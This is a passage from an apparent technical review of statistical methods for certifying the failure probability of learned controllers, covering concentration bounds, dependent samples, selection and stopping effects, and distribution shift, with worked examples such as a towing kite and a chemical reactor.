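The researchers applied it to a simulated kite that tows a boat and must stay at least 100 metres up. The kite pulls hardest close to that limit. They trained four neural networks to imitate a slower controller that aimed to keep a safety margin of 0, 2, 4 or 6 metres above the limit. Each run lasted 60 simulated seconds, with random wind and a random starting state, and counted as a failure if the kite ever dropped below 100 metres. They aimed to certify a failure probability of at most 2% with 99.9999% confidence, allowing three failures. The formula requires 1,388 runs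 for this.

| Safety distance | Failures in 1,388 runs | Average pull on the tether | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 728 | 227.5 kN | Rejected |
| 2 m | 8 | 226.0 kN | Rejected |
| 4 m | 3 | 224.2 kN | Passed |
| 6 m | 1 | 222.2 kN | Passed |

Of the two controllers that passed, Karg and colleagues preferred the 4-metre version because it pulled harder. A test that allowed no failures would have rejected all four.

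The formula overestimates the number of runs needed. Solving the binomial condition directly gives 1,138, about 18% fewer. With Hoeffding's inequality, certifying a 2% bound on the failure probability after three failures would take about 19,300 runs.

Adding candidates increases the required number of scenarios only slightly, because $M$ appears only inside a logarithm. With 1,000 controllers instead of four, the tester would need 1,744 scenarios, but would have to simulate every controller on each of them.

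Vincent and colleagues tested 20 plans for a simulated robot hand turning an egg. They computed a bound on the cost of each plan from 30 runs, then picked the plan with the lowest bound, without correcting for the number of plans. Each bound held with 80% confidence, but the winner's bound held less often than that, because the selection favours plans whose runs happened to have low costs. To restore 80% confidence for the winner, they had to compute each bound at 98.9% confidence.

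The theorem of Karg and colleagues also applies to measurements that are not simply pass or fail. For each run, they recorded how far the kite's lowest point was above or below the limit. They set aside the three worst runs and used the next worst as the certified level. For the 4-metre version, this level was 0.316 metres above the limit, so at most 2% of runs would take the kite lower.

### Averages of costs and scores

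The exact binomial bound applies only to outcomes of 0 or 1, so it cannot certify an average repair bill or a score that combines several criteria. For such outcomes, the *empirical Bernstein bound* estimates the variance from the data and can be tighter than Hoeffding's bound when that variance is small.

Maurer and Pontil start from Bennett's inequality. For outcomes between 0 and 1 with true variance $V$, it gives a margin of

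$$\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

Nobody knows $V$, so they prove that the sample variance is unlikely to fall far below it. They then give half of the error level to each of the two statements, which replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(2/\delta)$. Their bound on the true mean is

$$\text{sample mean} + \sqrt{\frac{2V_n\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

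where $V_n$ is the sample variance, computed with $n-1$ in the denominator. Of the factor 7/3 in the last term, 1/3 comes from Bennett's inequality and 2 from the uncertainty about the variance.

Suppose the damage from a run is always between \$0 and \$50,000, and the damage in 1,000 runs has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of \$1,000. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's margin on the average damage is \$1,935, while the empirical Bernstein margin is \$517. Most of the \$517 comes from the last term, which would remain even if every run did the same damage. If the standard deviation were above about \$17,500, Hoeffding's margin would be smaller.

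Vincent and colleagues use another bound for average costs, equivalent to one that Anderson published in 1969. It replaces the costs of the cheapest 3.87% of runs, a share given by Hoeffding's formula, with the upper limit of \$50,000. If those runs cost nothing, the margin is \$1,935, the same as Hoeffding's. If they cost \$10,000 on average, the margin falls to \$1,548. The bound is therefore never worse than Hoeffding's, but it is no tighter for rare failures, because the cheapest runs all cost zero.

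The newest bounds for such averages come from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, who describe them in terms of gambling. They test whether the mean could be $m$ by imagining a gambler who starts with \$1 and bets on each outcome before seeing it. The odds are fair if the mean is $m$, so in that case the chance of ever reaching \$100 is at most 1%. If the gambler reaches \$100, the test rules out $m$ with 99% confidence.

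With a failure indicator, the gambler tries to rule out a failure probability of 1% or more by betting that the next run will succeed. Staking everything multiplies the money by 1/0.99 after each success, which takes it past \$100 on run 459, as in the zero-failure rule. But a single failure loses all the money. If the gambler stakes only half the money each time, reaching \$100 takes 915 runs without a failure. Each failure then halves the money, and recovering the loss takes about 138 more successes.

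Good betting strategies adjust the stake to the outcomes seen so far. In simulations, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that their intervals were much narrower than those from Hoeffding's inequality or empirical Bernstein bounds. The tester can also check the gambler's money after every run and stop whenever it reaches the target, because the 1% limit covers the whole game. The exact binomial bound is still better for plain failure counts with a fixed number of runs.

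### The bounds on the same data

| Data | Confidence | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Chernoff | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 1,000 runs | 95% | 3.87% | 0.86% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 12 failures in 1,000 runs | 95% | 5.07% | 3.00% | 2.25% | 1.94% |
| 256 failures in 64,000 runs | 99% | 1.00% | 0.50% | 0.48% | 0.46% |
| 45 failures in 34,980 runs | 99% | 0.94% | 0.23% | 0.20% | 0.18% |

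The last row uses the failure count implied by Hertneck and colleagues' published reactor figures. They certified a failure probability of at most 1%, but the exact bound gives 0.18% for the same runs. Under that bound, the network could have failed more than 300 times in 34,980 runs and still met the 1% target. Or they could have planned for 1,001 runs and allowed three failures, which would have cut the validation effort by a factor of 35.

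With large samples, the three alternatives give similar bounds because most of the improvement comes from using the right variance. With small samples, the empirical Bernstein bound can be looser than Hoeffding's. After 50 runs without a failure, at 95% confidence, the empirical Bernstein bound is 17.6%, Hoeffding's is 17.3%, and the exact bound is 5.8%.

### When Hoeffding's inequality is still useful

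There is little reason to publish the Hoeffding bound for a plain failure count, since statistical software calculates the exact bound instantly. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful in proofs and for planning, where its simple formula gives the largest margin any result could require.

Hoeffding's bound also applies to costs, scores and importance-weighted failure indicators. The empirical Bernstein and betting bounds do too, but their formulas are more complicated.

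Hoeffding's inequality also allows runs with different failure probabilities, such as a mix of dry-road and wet-road tests. The total number of failures then does not follow a binomial distribution, so the proof of the exact bound does not apply without changes. Maurer and Pontil prove that their bound also holds here, so a tester with mixed road conditions and few failures can still get a tighter certificate than Hoeffding's.

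## Which samples count as independent?

The formulas for a certificate assume that samples are independent, so counting related states as separate samples can greatly overstate the evidence. Suppose a tester starts 100 runs and records 1,000 states along each. Hoeffding's margin at 95% confidence is 0.39 percentage points if all 100,000 states count as independent samples, but 12.2 points if each run counts only once. The formulas are also unreliable when a tester picks a controller because it did well on the sample, or stops sampling because the results look good.

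### States along one run

Suppose a tester wants to bound the share of time steps at which a learned controller's command is off by more than some limit. Successive states in a run are nearly the same, so a controller that is wrong at one step is probably still wrong at the next. In the extreme case, the controller is wrong at every step of a run or at none.

If 1% of runs are bad, the chance that 100 runs include no bad one is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The tester then sees 100,000 good states and certifies that at most 0.39% of states are bad, when the true share is 1%. The bound is therefore false 37% of the time instead of 5%.

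The simplest remedy is to compute one number per run. Hertneck and colleagues did this for their chemical reactor with an indicator that covered the whole run. A tester who cares about time steps can instead compute the share of bad steps in each run. Each share lies between 0 and 1 and the runs are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the 100 shares however strongly the steps within a run are correlated. It gives a margin of 12.2 percentage points.

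Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, use this approach to check whether a learned controller stabilises a system. They average an energy-like quantity over $M$ runs of $T$ steps each. The chance that the observed average is too low by $\beta$ or more is at most

$$e^{-2M\beta^2/w^2},$$

where $w$ is the width of the range in which a single run's average can lie. The run length $T$ does not appear. Longer runs help in a different way, by bringing the average over $T$ steps closer to the long-run average that determines stability. With a fixed simulation budget, the tester therefore has to trade many short runs against fewer long ones.

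When the runs have similar shares of bad steps, the empirical Bernstein bound recovers some of the lost precision. If 1,000 runs all had the same share, its margin would be 0.9 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for Hoeffding's. With only 100 such runs, its margin would still be 8.7 points.

### Spacing the samples

Sometimes only one long run is available, for example when the system is a machine already at work. In *Event-triggered Learning for Linear Quadratic Control*, Schlüter, Solowjow and Trimpe (2019) monitor such a machine to decide when its controller needs a new model. Their program adds up the operating cost over a stretch of time and compares the total with the cost the current model predicts. Neighbouring stretches belong to the same run, so their costs are dependent.

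Leaving a gap between stretches weakens the dependence. In the paper's simulation, each stretch and each gap lasts 60 steps, so twenty cost samples take 2,340 steps, of which 1,140 go unused. The gap works because the system is stable and linear. If $A$ is the matrix that advances the state by one step and $X$ is the covariance of a single state, the covariance between states $r$ steps apart is $A^r X$, which shrinks towards zero as $r$ grows. For states with a joint Gaussian distribution, zero covariance means independence.

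The covariance gets close to zero without reaching it. Schlüter and colleagues concede that "approximate independence still does not allow us to apply Hoeffding" but proceed as if the independence were exact. They prefer another method, which computes the distribution of the total cost over 200 steps, including all the correlations. It detected changes in the system at an error level of 1%, while the Hoeffding version needed 25%. However, it assumes linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, so it does not apply to a neural network controller.

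A tester can make spacing rigorous by bounding the remaining dependence. If replacing the spaced samples with independent ones would change the probability of any event by at most $\tau$, the chance of a false bound is at most $\delta + \tau$. With $\tau = 0.01$, for example, a tester could compute the margin at $\delta = 0.04$ and still claim 95% confidence. However, a tester rarely has a way to find $\tau$ for a learned controller.

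### Hoeffding bounds for Markov chains

A version of Hoeffding's inequality also applies to dependent states if they form a *Markov chain*, a process in which the next state depends on the past only through the current state. A simulated controller fits this description if the state includes all of the controller's memory.

If the chain runs long enough, the share of time it spends in each region usually settles down to a *stationary distribution*, written $\pi$. Let $p_\pi$ be the failure probability of a state drawn from $\pi$. For a chain that starts in $\pi$,

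$$\Pr\left(p_\pi - \hat p \ge \epsilon\right) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}\, 2n\epsilon^2\right).$$

The number $\rho$ is the largest possible correlation between a quantity computed from the current state and one computed from the next. It is 0 for independent samples, which gives back the original inequality. Otherwise $n$ dependent states are worth $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ independent ones. For 100,000 states at 95% confidence:

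| $\rho$ | Equivalent independent samples | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.39 points |
| 0.9 | 5,263 | 1.7 points |
| 0.99 | 503 | 5.5 points |
| 0.999 | 50 | 17.3 points |

*A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains* (Kachaiev, 2026) gives a short proof of this bound, which Fan and colleagues published in 2021. For a Markov chain, the expected value of the product in Hoeffding's proof no longer equals the product of the expected values, but Kachaiev shows that it is at most a product of $n$ separate factors. Each factor satisfies a version of Hoeffding's lemma with the exponent multiplied by $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$, and the rest of Hoeffding's proof is unchanged.

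The proof compares the sampled chain with a simpler one that stays at its current state with probability $\rho$ and otherwise draws a fresh state from $\pi$. With $\rho = 0.99$, the simpler chain keeps each draw for 100 steps on average, so 100,000 steps contain about 1,000 fresh draws. These are equivalent to only about 500 independent samples because some draws last much longer than others and get more weight in the average. A two-state chain of this kind also shows that the factor $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ cannot be improved in general.

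The bound is hard to use for learned controllers. Any upper limit on $\rho$ can replace the exact value, but a tester with only a black-box simulator cannot calculate one. In a deterministic simulation, the current state determines the next, so $\rho$ is 1 as long as the state keeps varying, and the bound gives no guarantee.

The certificate also applies to $\pi$, the distribution of states the system visits in the long run, rather than to the distribution $D$ of starting states. A ten-second braking run never settles into a long-run pattern. If the chain starts from a distribution other than $\pi$, the chance of a false bound can grow. When no state is more than 100 times as likely at the start as under $\pi$, the right-hand side of the inequality grows by at most a factor of 100. For $\rho = 0.99$, keeping the same confidence despite a factor of 100 widens the margin from 5.5 to 8.7 points.

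In some chains, dependence on the earlier state doesn't weaken after one step but weakens considerably over several. *Hoeffding's lemma for Markov Chains and its applications to statistical learning* (2018) handles these chains by splitting the run into $k$ interleaved chains, each made of every $k$-th state, and combining the results. The margin is as wide as if the tester had kept only every $k$-th state. Schlüter and colleagues did something similar, but the 2018 proof accounts for the remaining dependence. Where a simulator is easy to restart, separate runs are better because the tester doesn't need to know $\rho$.

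### Test cases that come in groups

The same problem arises whenever test cases share something. A tester might simulate 1,000 braking runs on only 20 computer-generated roads, or ask a language model ten questions about each of 100 passages. If the model misreads a passage, it may get several of that passage's questions wrong.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction. If groups contain $m$ items each and two items in the same group have correlation $r$, the variance of the overall average is larger by a factor of

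$$1 + (m-1)r.$$

With ten questions per passage and a correlation of 0.3 between scores on the same passage, the variance of the average score is 3.7 times what it would be if the questions were independent, so 1,000 questions give about as much precision as 270 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought statistics of this kind to language-model testing, drawing on work in economics by Abadie and colleagues on when to adjust for clustering.

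Such error bars usually rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent samples approximately follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on this with fewer than a few hundred data points, and one of its examples is a benchmark with 20 questions. With grouped data, the number of groups matters more than the number of items, so 1,000 runs on 20 roads may be no better than that benchmark.

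To get a bound with guaranteed confidence, the tester can treat each group as a single sample, just as with runs. One hundred passages then give a Hoeffding margin of 12.2 points, no matter how many questions each contains. This requires the passages to be independent draws. If they have different numbers of questions, the average of the passage scores will differ from the share of questions the model gets wrong, and the tester should specify which of the two the certificate bounds.

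Some dependence makes a certificate stronger. If a tester draws from a finite list without replacement, no item is drawn twice, so the sample is more informative. Suppose 299 scenarios drawn this way from a list of 1,000 produce no failures. At 95% confidence, at most eight scenarios on the list fail, or 0.8%. Drawing with replacement would give a bound of 1%.

### Choosing among controllers

The tester must also fix the controller before drawing the sample. If the tester uses the same sample to choose among candidates, the choice favours those that did well on it by luck, as with the robot-hand plans of Vincent and colleagues.

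Suppose 20 controllers each fail in exactly 1% of runs, and a tester runs each one 299 times. Each controller has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, in which case the zero-failure rule would certify an upper bound just under 1% on its failure probability. If the controllers fail independently of each other, there is a 64% chance that at least one finishes without a failure.

One remedy is to divide the error level by the number of candidates $M$, as in the theorem of Karg and colleagues. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 20 controllers, each gets an error level of 0.0025, and the zero-failure rule requires 597 runs per controller instead of 299, or 11,940 in total. Every controller that passes then has a valid certificate.

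Using fresh data can take far fewer runs when the tester needs only one controller. The tester could compare all 20 on 100 scenarios, choose the best, and then test that one on 299 new scenarios at the full error level. This takes 2,299 runs. If the chosen controller fails the final test, the tester cannot retest it or move on to the runner-up without accounting for the extra attempt.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* uses both remedies to certify an image classifier under random noise. Its procedure uses one batch of noisy images to choose a label and a fresh batch to bound that label's probability. It also needs bounds on the rival labels' probabilities, so it divides $\delta$ among all the bounds it computes from the fresh batch.

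A tester who can rank the controllers in advance can avoid dividing $\delta$. Suppose the controllers differ only in their top speed. The tester starts with the slowest, tests each one at the full error level of 5%, and stops at the first that fails the test. Every controller that passed gets a certificate, and the chance that at least one certificate is false is still at most 5%. This is because the tester can issue a false certificate only if the first unsafe controller in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most 5%.

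Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, use this method to choose training data for robots. They consider 12 candidate thresholds, from strict to lenient, for deciding which recorded runs are safe enough to learn from. The method produced a certificate in 65% of trials on one task and 51% on another, compared with 30% on both tasks when they divided $\delta$ equally among the thresholds.

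### Retraining after a failed test

Designers often test a controller, find that it fails too frequently, retrain it and test again, so they have no fixed list of candidates. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) studies this cycle and derives sample sizes for which a single error level covers every round.

Since nobody knows in advance how many rounds there will be, the designer can give each one a smaller share of $\delta$. One choice is to give round $k$ the share

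$$\delta_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2}\,\frac{\delta}{k^2},$$

because these shares add up to $\delta$ even if the rounds go on forever. To certify a failure probability of at most 1% at 95% overall confidence, the first round needs 348 runs without a failure, the second 486 and the tenth 806.

Each round also needs new samples. A designer who has used failures from earlier scenarios to improve a controller cannot reuse those scenarios to show that it is now safe. The guarantee in *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) requires new samples in each round for both design and validation.

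The reactor procedure of Hertneck and colleagues has such a loop. If a network fails validation, the designer retrains it and validates again, each time at the full 1% error level. Under the stated theory, the chance that an inadequate network has passed can be as high as 10% after ten attempts.

### Stopping when the results look good

Even with a single finished controller, a tester can overstate the confidence of a test by letting the results decide when it ends. Suppose the aim is to certify a failure probability of at most 1% with 95% confidence, using the exact binomial bound. The test needs 299 runs if no run fails, 473 if one fails and 628 if two fail. If the tester starts with 299 runs and continues to 473 or 628 only when failures make it necessary, the overall confidence is below 95%.

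Each of these tests is valid if the tester commits to it in advance, but the combination is not. For a system that fails in exactly 1% of runs, there are three ways to pass:

- No failure in the first 299 runs. The probability is $0.99^{299} \approx 4.95\%$.
- One failure in the first 299 runs and none in the next 174. The probability is $299 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{472} \approx 2.60\%$.
- Two failures in the first 473 runs, at least one of them in the first 299, and none in the next 155. There are 96,577 possible positions for the two failures, so the probability is $96{,}577 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99^{626} \approx 1.79\%$.

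The total is about 9.3%, nearly twice the stated error level, and further extensions would raise it again. With no limit on the number of runs, the system would pass at some point with probability 1, because a random count eventually falls below its expected value by any chosen number of standard deviations.

Hertneck and colleagues' rule was to add runs until the bound passed, up to a maximum number. The number of runs therefore depended on the results, so their stated 99% confidence does not follow from Hoeffding's inequality.

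Here, though, Hoeffding's inequality is loose enough that the error does no harm. A network that fails in exactly 1% of runs would pass only if its failure count were more than 16 standard deviations below the expected value, whatever the sample size at the time of the check. By the Chernoff bound, the probability of this is below $10^{-58}$ for each check. Over a billion checks, the total would still be below $10^{-49}$, so the looseness covers repeated retraining too.

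This works only because the target is far from 50%. With a target of 50%, a count 3.3 standard deviations below expectation would be enough to certify it, and repeated checks would eventually produce such a count. A tester who replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a tighter bound also loses the protection. For example, the exact bound of 0.18% for the reactor data holds only if the researchers chose the number of runs, 34,980, in advance.

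### Bounds that allow repeated checks

If the tester plans a few checks, the simplest correction is again to divide $\delta$ among them. Three checks at an error level of 5%/3 each come after 408, 603 and 773 runs. Under this plan, a system that fails in exactly 1% of runs passes about 3.3% of the time.

A tester who wants to check after every run can use a *confidence sequence*. This is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that all hold at once with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The tester can then stop at any time and for any reason.

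The betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas produces such sequences. To rule out a failure probability of 1% or more at an error level of 5%, the gambler must turn \$1 into \$20. If the gambler always stakes half the money, this takes 595 runs with no failures, 734 with one failure, or 872 with two.

| | No failures | One failure | Two failures | Chance that a system failing 1% of the time passes |
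|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full error level at each check | 299 runs | 473 runs | 628 runs | 9.3% |
| Error level divided by three | 408 runs | 603 runs | 773 runs | 3.3% |
| Half-stake betting | 595 runs | 734 runs | 872 runs | At most 5%, with unlimited checks |

Betting against one target only shows whether the system meets that target. To get a bound that updates after each run, the tester can spread the initial dollar evenly over bets on every possible failure probability between 0 and 1. After $n$ runs with $k$ failures, the gambler's money in a game that is fair when the true value is $p$ equals

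$$\frac{\int_0^1 q^k(1-q)^{n-k}\,dq}{p^k(1-p)^{n-k}} = \frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}}.$$

By a result that Jean Ville proved in 1939, the chance that this ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The certified bound is therefore the largest $p$ for which

$$\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k} \ge \frac{\delta}{n+1}.$$

For the reactor network, with 45 failures in 34,980 runs, this gives a bound of about 0.25% at 99% confidence. That is slightly looser than the exact bound of 0.18%, but it holds whatever the researchers' reason for stopping when they did. The gap is wider with small samples. Certifying 1% at 95% confidence takes 984 runs without a failure with this method, compared with 595 for the half-stake bet and 299 for a test of fixed length.

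### How many of the issued certificates are false?

Even if a tester meets all these conditions, the share of issued certificates that are false can exceed $\delta$, as in the earlier example of a buyer sorting 1,000 controllers. Haroon and Fleming measured this share on recorded data from simulated robots.

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a controller from recorded runs without any new trials. One program for this setting scores each recorded run for safety and keeps those above a threshold. It then checks a random sample of 200 runs from the whole collection to certify that at most 25% of the runs it kept are unsafe, with an error level of 10%. If no threshold passes, it issues no certificate. The certificate covers only the training data. On one task, 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, yet a controller trained on them had an average safety cost of 59, against a limit of 20.

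The researchers knew which recorded runs were unsafe, so they could check every certificate. For each task they repeated the random draw of 200 runs 2,000 times for each of three trained scoring models:

| Task | Draws that led to a certificate | Certificates that were false |
|---|---|---|
| CarRun | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 7% |
| CarGoal1 | 33% | 13% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 20% |
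| PointGoal2 | 5% | 100% |
| Ant | Under 1% | 100% |

On every task, the procedure issued false certificates in at most the permitted 10% of draws. In PointGoal2, for example, the rate was 4.7%. But every certificate it issued for PointGoal2 was false, because even the strictest threshold left too many unsafe runs in the selection.

The share of false certificates among those issued is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{\Pr(\text{the procedure issues a certificate})}.$$

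For HalfCheetah this limit is about 42%, compared with the observed 20%. For PointGoal2 it is above 100%, so it is useless. Because of this limit, a certificate from a procedure that nearly always refuses deserves little trust.

In practice, a tester has only one sample and must estimate from it how often the procedure would issue a certificate. Haroon and Fleming tried this on 40 combinations of task and scoring model. The resulting limit was correct in all 24 combinations where at least a tenth of draws led to a certificate. It was too low in 15 of the other 16, where certificates were rare and the estimate overstated how often they occurred.

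They also tried to estimate the chance of a false certificate directly from the sample that had passed. The average estimate was 4%, while the true average was 43%. A sample that passes tends to look cleaner than the data it came from, so it can't be used to tell how much its passing depended on luck. A developer who publishes a certificate should therefore also publish the number of failed attempts before it.

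## What does the certificate say about states drawn from another distribution?

A certificate bounds the failure probability only under the distribution that the tester sampled. If the states encountered in use follow a different distribution, the failure probability can be several times the certified bound, and more runs from the old distribution don't help.

### One system, several failure probabilities

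Suppose a system's state is a vehicle's speed as a fraction of its top speed, and the controller fails at every speed above 0.99. If the tester draws speeds uniformly between 0 and 1, the failure probability is 1%, and 10,000 draws produce about 100 failures. At an error level of 0.01, Hoeffding's margin is $\sqrt{\ln 100/20{,}000} \approx 0.0152$, so the certified bound is about 2.5%.

In use, the vehicle mostly travels fast. Suppose its speed $x$ has density $10x^9$, which is the density of the largest of ten uniform draws. The failure probability is then

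$$\int_{0.99}^{1} 10x^9\,dx = 1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%,$$

nearly four times the certified bound.

The certificate is still true, because it concerns uniformly drawn speeds. But if it is read as a claim about speeds in use, it is false almost every time instead of one time in a hundred. The bound would reach 9.6% only if the sample contained at least 805 failures, more than 70 standard deviations above the expected 100.

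More uniform samples make the misreading worse. With 3 failures in 300 runs, the bound is 9.8%, which happens to hold for the speeds in use, where the failure probability is 9.6%. With 10,000 failures in a million runs, the bound is 1.15%. It approaches 1%, the failure probability for uniform speeds, which is far below the 9.6% that applies to the vehicle's owner. A tighter inequality has the same effect. For 100 failures in 10,000 runs, the exact binomial bound is about 1.3%, even further from 9.6% than Hoeffding's.

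### How far apart can the two failure probabilities be?

Write $D$ for the sampling distribution and $Q$ for the *target distribution*, the one the certificate is meant to be about. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of states:

$$\mathrm{TV}(D, Q) = \max_A |D(A) - Q(A)|.$$

The two failure probabilities can't differ by more than this:

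$$|p_Q - p_D| \le \mathrm{TV}(D, Q).$$

If $F$ is the set of failing states, then $p_D = D(F)$ and $p_Q = Q(F)$. The difference between the failure probabilities is therefore one of the differences over which the maximum is taken, so it cannot exceed that maximum. The bound also holds if the system fails in a state only some of the time. The difference is then largest when the system always fails in the states that $Q$ makes more likely than $D$ does and never fails elsewhere, and the first argument covers that case.

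The argument assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that different states occur in use but each state has the same chance of failure as in testing. The tester can then add the total variation distance between $D$ and $Q$ to the certified bound and state that $p_Q \le \hat p + \epsilon + \mathrm{TV}(D, Q)$ with confidence $1 - \delta$.

In the example, $10x^9$ exceeds the uniform density at speeds above 0.774. The vehicle in use exceeds that speed 92.3% of the time, and a uniform draw exceeds it 22.6% of the time, so the distance is about 0.70. The corrected certificate is that the vehicle fails at most 72.2% of the time. This is true and useless. Other speed distributions give the following results for the same controller and the same 10,000 uniform draws:

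| Density of speed in use | True failure probability | Distance from uniform | Certified bound plus distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ (uniform) | 1% | 0 | 2.5% |
| $2x$ | 2.0% | 0.25 | 27.5% |
| $10x^9$ | 9.6% | 0.70 | 72.2% |
| $10(1-x)^9$ | $10^{-20}$ | 0.70 | 72.2% |
| $100x^{99}$ | 63.4% | 0.945 | 97.0% |

The distance measures the size of a shift, but not whether it moves towards the failures. A vehicle that mostly travels slowly is as far from uniform as one that mostly travels fast, though the slow one almost never fails. The distance is therefore helpful mainly when it is very small. For example, a distance of 0.005 adds half a percentage point to the bound. A tester who knows both densities can do better by weighting the samples.

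The second row of the table also shows that the word "uniform" is ambiguous. If a tester draws the vehicle's kinetic energy uniformly, instead of its speed, the speed has density $2x$. Two testers could therefore both report uniform sampling while certifying failure probabilities that differ by a factor of two.

### Uniform samples and visited states

The mismatch often comes from how the tester picked the states. *L1-DRAC* (2025), a paper on adaptive control, lists several sources of mismatch for learned controllers: training in a simulator, different starting conditions, and data produced by a different controller.

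Uniform sampling, as in the reactor and braking tests, is common because it needs no knowledge of how people will use the system. The choice of which set to sample from matters as much as sampling it uniformly. For example, the certificate in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* covers a set of 256 random seeds and doesn't apply to seeds outside it.

With many state variables, a uniform sample may contain hardly any of the states that occur in operation. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that, as the number of dimensions grows, the states a system visits fill a negligible fraction of the domain. Suppose a controller keeps every state variable in the middle half of its range. The visited region is then a quarter of the domain with two variables, about 0.1% with ten, and about one millionth with twenty.

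Out of 10,000 uniform samples in ten dimensions, only about ten would fall in the visited region. A controller that failed at every visited state and nowhere else would have a failure probability of 0.1% under uniform sampling, and would easily get a certificate. Conversely, a controller that works at every state it visits may fail the test because of states it never reaches.

### Starting states and later states

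If the failure indicator depends on a single state (for example, whether the controller's command there is off by more than some limit), a certificate from sampled starting states covers only the first step of a run, because the controller's commands help determine every later state.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell describe this problem for *imitation learning*, in which a controller learns to copy an expert's decisions. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), they write $d_\pi^t$ for the distribution of states at step $t$ when controller $\pi$ runs, and $d_\pi$ for the average of these distributions over the run. The training data come from the expert's own $d_\pi$. After one mistake, the learned controller may face states that the expert never met, which are therefore missing from its training data. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution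 in Robotics* (2026) describes the same problem in current robots, and notes that engineers often cite it as a reason to have a robot carry out several actions per decision, which reduces the number of decisions in a run.

Changing the controller can change the distribution of later states even if the distribution of starting states stays the same. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) gives an extreme example. The state $x$ starts uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and is safe as long as it does not fall below 0. The designer's model has the wrong sign for the control, so a positive command that raises $x$ in the model lowers it in reality.

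In one numerical version, the test controller always sends the command $-0.3$. This pushes $x$ upwards, so every run is safe. The designer measures the model's error on these runs, finds that it is at most about 1.34 in 90% of them, and builds that value into a new controller as a safety margin. To guard against an error of that size, the new controller starts each run with a command between 0.84 and 1.34. In reality this drives $x$ down and makes every run unsafe, so the probability of a safe run falls from 1 to 0 even though the starting distribution is the same.

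Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the guarantee requires a controller fixed in advance, but here the controller depends on the margin, which depends on the runs the controller produces. Their method handles this circular dependence in small steps. In each round, it collects new runs under the current controller and enlarges the margin by an upper bound on how much the next change of controller could increase the error.

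*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) describes a similar risk in power grids. A fast program scores possible equipment outages, and the operator skips the detailed check for those that look harmless. If a learned controller puts the grid under more stress, the same score goes with a higher chance of a violation, so a score limit calibrated on past data can let through too many violations. The paper's method instead calibrates on a fresh sample from current conditions.

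### From a failure rate per state to one per run

People who use a controller usually care about whole runs, so it is tempting to multiply a bound per state by the number of steps. Let $q_t$ be the probability that step $t$ of a run fails, and let $\bar q$ be the average of $q_1, \dots, q_T$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

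$$\Pr(\text{at least one of the } T \text{ steps fails}) \le q_1 + \dots + q_T = T\bar q.$$

The steps can depend on each other in any way, but $\bar q$ must be the failure rate under $d_\pi$, the distribution of states that this controller's own runs produce, averaged over all $T$ steps. The factor $T$ is necessary when no run contains more than one failing step. If every bad run fails at all $T$ steps, the probability of a bad run is only $\bar q$.

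A certified bound of 2.5% per state adds up to 250% over a run of 100 steps, so it doesn't limit the probability that the run fails. To certify that at most 1% of such runs fail, the tester would need a bound of 0.01% per state. Under the zero-failure rule, that takes 46,050 independent states at 99% confidence. To keep the states independent, the tester would have to start a new run for each one, simulate up to a randomly chosen step, and record only that state. At about 50 steps per recorded state, the total is roughly 2.3 million steps. Testing whole runs certifies the same 1% directly with 459 runs, or 45,900 steps.

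Multiplying by $T$ can fail when the error rate comes from another controller's states. Ross and colleagues cite a theorem that a controller with error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's states can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes per run, where $\epsilon$ here is an error rate and not a margin. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for the square. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If the controller is lost from then on, it gets all the remaining $T - t + 1$ steps wrong. Adding up the cases gives an expected

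$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t+1)\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1} \le T^2\epsilon$$

mistakes. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the sum is about 4.9. Had the error rate on the expert's states carried over to the controller's own, there would be only 0.1 mistakes per run.

The square applies to the number of mistakes, not to the chance of making one. If the expert is deterministic, the controller follows the same path as the expert until its first mistake, so the probability of at least one mistake is still at most $T\epsilon$. In the example, this probability is 9.5%. A tester whose failure indicator is "the run contains a mistake" can therefore use the expert's states, but one who counts mistakes or adds up costs cannot.

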